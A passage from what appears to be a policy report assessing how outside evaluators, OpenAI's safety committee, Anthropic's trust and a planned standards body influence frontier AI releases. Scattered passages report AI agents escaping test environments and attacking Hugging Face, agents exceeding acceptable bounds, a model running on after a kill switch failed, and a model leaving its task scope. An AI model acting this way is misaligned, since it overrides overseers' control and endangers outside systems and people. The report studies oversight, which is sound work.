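The study therefore scores 0. It would score 2 if Anthropic had revised a launch plan after reading METR's draft. It might score 1 if Anthropic added the warning to investors because of METR's questions, since the warning could count as a changed document. METR had been interviewing staff for weeks by the time the warning was added, but there is no public evidence that its questions prompted it.

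### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, which it presented partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government. It was also under pressure from California, which sued the company that week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

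OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Their assignments appear at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
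- **Transluce**, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

These are useful subjects, and the assessors will see things that outside testers usually don't, such as training data, source code and unreleased models. But each assessor will see only what OpenAI considers necessary for the assignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

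Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models, so it could provide unusually direct evidence on whether safety findings affect what OpenAI deploys.

OpenAI controls much of the assessors' contact with its staff. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, Mother Jones reports. Apollo's researchers can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

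Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a failed safety test, Apollo would need either a document proving it or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours but makes it harder to report problems that nobody wrote down.

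The other assessors have different rights. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the public may know least about the risks of these models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI usually offers to pay outside assessors, but Goodfire has unusually close commercial ties to the company. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That may be good for safety, since engineers who help correct a model's behaviour can change it directly, but it doesn't provide an independent judgement of OpenAI.

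### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also thought it made little sense to compare the assessors with employees, because the assessors could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no access to Slack.

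Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's phrase was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another dismissed researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge.

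OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now be less willing to speak openly to an assessor. The former employees have a grievance, but the published terms support their main criticism.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and could request statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads related work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

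The lack of agreed standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised. Anthropic had announced much broader access a month earlier under the same conditions, and METR had published a proposal that OpenAI could have followed. A better defence of OpenAI is that the programme is new. OpenAI may want to learn from short projects before giving outsiders broad access to its systems, and it could still extend the terms later. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, regarded the agreements as reasonable first steps, though he called METR's assignment extremely narrow.

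Even the narrow approach can lead to changes. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a summer pilot. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The pilot scores 1 because deployment includes internal use and OpenAI credits the findings with strengthening its safeguards.

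### How much assurance the programmes provide

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare the two programmes. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These differ from the access levels in the previous section, which concern tests of a single model.

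At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors need more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks more broadly across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

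AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered to their conclusions. METR, for example, cannot currently be sure that Anthropic has shown it every relevant document.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to AAL-2. It covers the company's incidents and practices as well as its models, and METR can look for evidence without requesting each item. But METR's first major study from inside Anthropic dealt with only one risk, so it would take a broader assessment to show that the arrangement provides AAL-2 assurance in practice.

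OpenAI's programme is better described as AAL-1 with some of the deeper access needed for AAL-2. Its assessors can examine training data and internal models, but their assignments are narrow and OpenAI chooses much of what they see. Together, the four studies fall short of a broad assessment, particularly if nobody can combine their confidential evidence. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

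The framework is not entirely independent of the evaluators, because its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in developers admitting more auditors. Still, evaluators would find some of its demands inconvenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between audit work and industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and OpenAI has negotiated different terms with each of its four.

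### No known duty to respond

None of the published terms requires Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a deployment until an evaluator has finished, respond to a finding in writing, or act on it. METR cannot block Anthropic's releases, although Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous for internal use, Anthropic could publish the warning and keep using the model.

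Anthropic's own safety policy comes closest to imposing a duty. The company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubled its pace of progress. But Anthropic decides whether it has reached that point, so METR's opinion does not trigger anything automatically. California could fine the company for violating its published policy. A critical report from METR might help the state show a violation, though the redactions would make that harder.

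OpenAI has at most one small obligation to respond. If Apollo asks it to confirm something an employee said and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal. This puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer factual questions, but doesn't oblige it to act on the answers.

A stronger agreement could require the company to reply to each serious finding before it expands use of the model. This would be much less intrusive than a veto, because the company could still go ahead after giving its reasons. Executives might still object that it would let an outside organisation with no responsibility for the business delay its work, and a company that feared such delays might admit fewer evaluators or choose more agreeable ones.

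Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors publish a redacted report but give the full version to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators. The evidence that METR could not publish would then reach people who could stop a deployment.

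## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors, none of whom represents users, civil society or other companies. This report includes it because it sits in the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can order the company to hold back a release. The other bodies lack that formal power, though METR can publish a warning about a model and OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode.

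### From recommendations to a veto

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, as it began training a new frontier model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists the committee's leaders as chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reports that one of its first tasks was a 90-day evaluation of OpenAI's safety processes, so the chief executive was helping to review his own company's work.

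After that review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and Taylor were no longer members. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

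Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model. The committee had already reviewed the tests of o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, but OpenAI did not report that the review had changed anything about the release.

The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors and a stake of about 26%, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been examining the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid their opposition.

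### What the attorneys general secured

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
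- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets on AI safety and security.
- On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
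- The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The clause on thresholds lets the committee refuse a launch that OpenAI's policy might allow. Suppose a new model scores just below the level at which the policy requires extra protection, but an outside tester finds that it conceals its mistakes. The committee could still stop the launch. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit goes well beyond catastrophic risks. The article gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. If the committee's remit is that broad, it could have blocked adult mode.

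Delaware obtained a similar power to stop releases. It also requires at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

That separation matters because the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has long criticised the restructuring. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone therefore help direct the company whose releases they review. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI had until late October to name the second foundation-only director and had not yet done so.

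The duty to consider only the mission is meant to deal with such conflicts, but outsiders will seldom know why a director voted a certain way. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the non-profit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The committee may also lack the staff to question what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Kolter said in court in 2026, but they work for the company. However, the California agreement requires the company to give the foundation reasonable staff and resources without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

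Neither the contract behind the approval right nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee must approve a risky internal test or only a launch.

### Who approves a release

OpenAI describes the process publicly in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. After staff test a model, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the safety committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

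OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and still applied in September 2026. It gives the committee oversight, whereas the California agreement gives it a right of approval. Together they suggest that the committee can still demand changes or refuse a release after management has approved it. It is less clear whether OpenAI has to wait for the committee's explicit approval. If it does, a member can delay a launch by asking for more time to read the evidence. Otherwise, the committee has to notice a problem and object before the launch date. Kolter has referred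 to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee routinely considers them before release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model at the Critical threshold, and it applies largely to external deployment. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this second framework, but enforcing some of the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework may depend mostly on management and the committee.

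### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

OpenAI and Microsoft previously ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most powerful models before deployment. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tried an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When a former OpenAI researcher described the trial to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that the trial had included an early version of GPT-4.

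The board came up again in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, did not think the model in question had posed a huge risk, but she thought the company should have followed the process anyway "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

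Jurors also heard about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released shortly before its directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. They watched video depositions from two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, Courthouse News reported. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch and had misrepresented the position of OpenAI's legal department, according to Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert on non-profit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that no board could accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported.

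McCauley had helped to dismiss Altman, and Molo was arguing a case against him, so neither was a neutral witness. But the dispute shows how an executive could get around an approval step without openly defying it, by persuading colleagues that a particular release doesn't need approval. The India trial went ahead without the board's consent, and there is no evidence that the board changed a release, so it scores 0.

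The current committee would be harder to bypass. Its approval right is in a contract, its chair can attend the company's board meetings, and California can go to court over a dispute about the state's agreement with OpenAI. But management could still decide that something was not a safety matter, particularly while the definition of a safety matter remains private.

### Two formal requests for delay

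The best evidence of the committee's influence is Kolter's testimony at the same trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, which Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported in their coverage of the trial. Kolter added that on many other occasions members had asked for more information before their final review, and that this had also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had met no pushback.

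This scores 2 on the scale of influence. Kolter was speaking under oath, and a formal request for delay implies the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. His testimony is better evidence than the unsupported claims many hosts make about their advisers.

Kolter's reported testimony still comes from the committee's own chair, at a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that its non-profit had real control. It does not identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons. It could describe anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to two months of work on a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee asked only for delays that management didn't much mind.

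The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays. A director who asks for another test before approving a model can slow the launch without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the company's staff may run that test earlier next time. If so, counting only the formal delays would understate the committee's influence.

### The decisions about Astra

OpenAI made several far-reaching decisions about its newest models between August and September 2026. The table lists the company's stated reasons and who gave them.

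| Decision | Date in 2026 | Reason given | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the development of Astra | 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | The company |
| Pause some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Security had to catch up with the models' capabilities | The company |
| Release GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber features restricted | 1–3 September | The model had reached the Critical threshold | Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, who work on safety at OpenAI |
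| Drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model did not meet OpenAI's safety requirements | Jain |

The first decision, to slow the release of Astra, followed OpenAI's written rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI told the White House about the delay and compared its approach with June 2025, when it had added safeguards and tests as its models neared the High threshold for biology. Staff could have applied the rule without prompting from the committee.

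The reason for the training pause is less clear. Reuters attributed it to the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, The Straits Times). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. The safeguards increased the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

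On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began the wider release two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

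If OpenAI kept to the California agreement, the committee either approved Astra's release or did not object to it. The news reports don't show which, or whether committee members asked for any of the restrictions.

Whoever approved Astra also had few written standards to judge it by. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no specific safeguards for models at the Critical threshold, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising Astra's protections when it needed them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, but OpenAI released Astra before finishing it. A committee that can overrule the thresholds is most useful in a case like this, where the written rules don't specify the safeguards.

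In the most striking of the four decisions, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developers' conference. ITPro reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it shipped to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. That report also mentions a halt to training of some of the company's most advanced models, but neither decision is attributed to the committee.

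Cancelling a release is a level 3 change and would be the committee's strongest result if its members had caused it. The committee scores 0 on all four decisions for now because public accounts describe them as management's choices.

The committee's defenders could reasonably reply that a veto works even when nobody uses it. If Jain's team expected Kolter to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, they had good reason to drop it themselves. But management also had other reasons to be careful, because California had opened a formal investigation that month and the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed the company. The committee's minutes, or an internal message about how its members were likely to vote, would help distinguish the effect of an expected veto from the effect of these other pressures.

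Even less is publicly known about the committee's role in the decisions that led to the attack. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to the cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this or about earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. That is an appropriate role, but the investigators may also have to examine whether the committee missed something.

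### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported. The safety committee is part of the foundation, and Bonta's office had signed the agreement on the committee's powers about a year earlier.

California alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that its tests were under strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Attorney General Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Reuters' *California AG Bonta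 filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* summarises the complaint as alleging that OpenAI developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures or oversight.

The state reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the law on unfair business practices. It does not appear to claim a breach of the 2025 agreement, and press coverage does not mention criticism of the committee by name. But if the state proves that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, the committee will be hard to defend, because it has authority over developing models as well as releasing them.

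Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he describes. A court could therefore impose safeguards that the committee had the power to require and that, according to the state, OpenAI lacked.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the suit, describes an approach that includes isolating models during research and closely monitoring those the company uses internally.

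Pusateri is right that other developers' models have also broken into outside systems during tests. This weakens the charge that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it doesn't show who was supervising the tests.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested the allegations. The foundation has so far kept private the records of what the committee knew and when, but the state may obtain them if the case continues.

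### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has put its main outside check elsewhere. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and does not ordinarily approve releases.

The Trust has used its power to elect directors, choosing Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Elected directors can replace a chief executive who repeatedly takes bad risks. That power is greater than the power to stop one model, but much slower to use. If the Trust objected to a model due for release within days, it would have to persuade the directors or the executives, while Kolter's committee could block the release in time.

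On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, and its committee can block a release. But most of the company's directors also sit on the foundation's board, so they would mostly be removing themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the directors they appoint, although Anthropic said when it set up the Trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust scores 0 because no public evidence connects its choice of directors to a changed release.

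### Whether an untested stop counts

Few developers describe even this much independent oversight. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 75%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The gap between these two scores was wider than for any other part of the frameworks, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries without waiting for new research.

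Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive in charge of risk, and it scored 75% on that measure. OpenAI's framework omits the powers that the attorneys general had secured two months earlier, so its score would not reflect them.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) defines control more strictly, as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. An auditor who can only warn or publish does not have control in this sense.

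They ask every developer who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer needs a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Without such a test, they treat the authority to stop as an unproven claim.

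OpenAI can answer part of this. The committee has a named chair, its current powers date from October 2025 at the latest, and Kolter has said that it formally requested a delay twice. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own each decision, because a committee can obscure who is responsible. They also say explicitly that the power to request a delay does not count in their test of who can stop a system. Kolter used the word "requested", though a request from a committee that can withhold approval carries much more weight than one from an adviser.

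The demand for a tested stop could create a bad incentive if people treated it as a quota. A committee might block a harmless model to prove that it could, and a developer with excellent internal testing might rarely give its committee a reason to intervene. The paper argues that the number of stops is not a score, and that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative. That number would include the delays that followed the committee's questions.

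The paper also recommends recording decisions made long before release, such as which incidents staff classed as minor and which training environments they filtered. Such a record would cover the June decision to let OpenAI's cyber evaluation continue, and would show whether the committee heard about the decision and had a chance to object.

OpenAI could test the committee's power without waiting for a dangerous model. It could run a drill in which the committee orders a halt shortly before a planned launch, and have an outside observer time how long the engineers take to comply. It could also publish the original and revised launch dates for the two models that Kolter's committee delayed, with the reason for each delay.

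## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set safety standards for several developers, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can hold back only OpenAI's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the plan told The Information in September. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified this account.

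OpenAI had already confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But the body's tentative name, launch date and functions come from unnamed sources and may change. It gets no score here because it is still only a plan and has no releases to influence. Its design still matters because older industries have tried several kinds of self-regulation, with very different results.

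### Demis Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and then its chief executive, published on X on 14 July 2026. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The companies would have less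 control than they do over the Frontier Model Forum, where they hold every board seat.

The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes much of the essay and explains how a review would work. The body would first choose benchmarks that define a "frontier-class" model. Developers with a model that met the definition would share each new model for up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. It would also test for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

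The body would update its tests every quarter at first and drop outdated ones. Later it would write its own secret tests, as MLCommons does.

Because the period is "up to" thirty days, a developer could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. A full thirty days would be a big improvement on the week or so that outside testers have often had, and slightly longer than the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice.

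Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A failed test could then stop a release, which would be level 3 on the scale of influence. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the risks were serious enough.

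Most of his rivals liked the idea. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", which does not commit him to submitting a model.

Dario Amodei had argued in June for a stronger body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that this agency could block model releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis's body would start with voluntary tests. However, Amodei's agency would need Congress to pass a law, while Hassabis hoped to have his body running within months, as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

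### What the companies now plan

The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight.

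The September plan differs from the July proposal in other ways too:

| Feature | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Board | Majority of independent experts | Not announced |
| Tests before release | The body tests models itself | The body sets standards for testing |
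| Incidents | Developers work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release | The body sets standards for reporting incidents |
| Outside auditors | The body encourages their development | The body certifies them |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, once passing the tests becomes compulsory | Not announced |
| Coordinated slowdown | Possible | Not announced |

Testing standards could still be useful, for example by giving every outside tester a minimum number of days, a helpful-only version of the model and the right to publish. If a developer ran an extra test to meet the standard, the Authority would score a 1. But the developer would still interpret the result and decide whether to launch.

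Incident reporting would warn developers about failures at other companies, including failures during training or internal use. But reporting every incident would overwhelm the Authority. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. The Authority would need a threshold that separates minor breaches from serious incidents like the one on 20 September, when an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it.

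Certification could prevent a company from hiring an unqualified or overly friendly auditor. It could also make auditors more cautious about criticising developers, since an auditor that criticised Google would rely on a body that Google had helped to create for its certificate. This effect would depend largely on whether developers had any say in withdrawing certificates.

The companies have not announced who can join, whether members would have to submit every frontier model, or whether the Authority would test models itself. They also have not explained what would happen to a member that ignored a standard. Unless they do, the Authority might have little more influence on releases than the Partnership on AI.

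### How FINRA enforces its rules

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches markets for manipulation, licenses industry workers and resolves disputes. Like an industry club, it is funded by its members' fees, but federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm that leaves FINRA generally has to leave the business.

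FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or ban a person from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty until then, partly for giving customers misleading information and for failures during outages.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to have that power without government review.

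The AI companies say they have based their plan on FINRA, but they have left out the features that make FINRA powerful. If the Authority expelled OpenAI, the company might lose some customers and an insurer might charge it more, but no law would stop it from selling its models.

Even FINRA's powers have not eliminated misconduct among US financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes these records, which allows customers to look up an adviser and made the study possible. The Authority could publish a similar record of each developer's breaches without legal power over releases, provided its members agreed to it in advance.

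The Council on Foreign Relations considers a FINRA-like body supervised by the SEC a potentially reasonable answer to AI companies' coordination problem. The companies now plan an unsupervised body, so that judgement lends their plan little support.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better example of companies improving one another's safety. US power companies set it up in 1979, within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

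INPO sends a team to each US plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches people at work, examines records and compares what it finds with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant and discusses the rating with the company's chief executive. The reports aren't public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others and want to avoid ranking last.

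A bad INPO inspection can cost a power company money as well as embarrass it, because the companies' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant, also backs up INPO.

The regulator mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because INPO's warnings had much more effect once the plant was shut. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO repeatedly warned the plant's owner about poor management and got little response. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put more pressure on the owner, whose top executives left in 1988.

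Nuclear companies also had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, because another serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. AI developers are now in a similar position. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic and Google also had to answer questions about their own tests.

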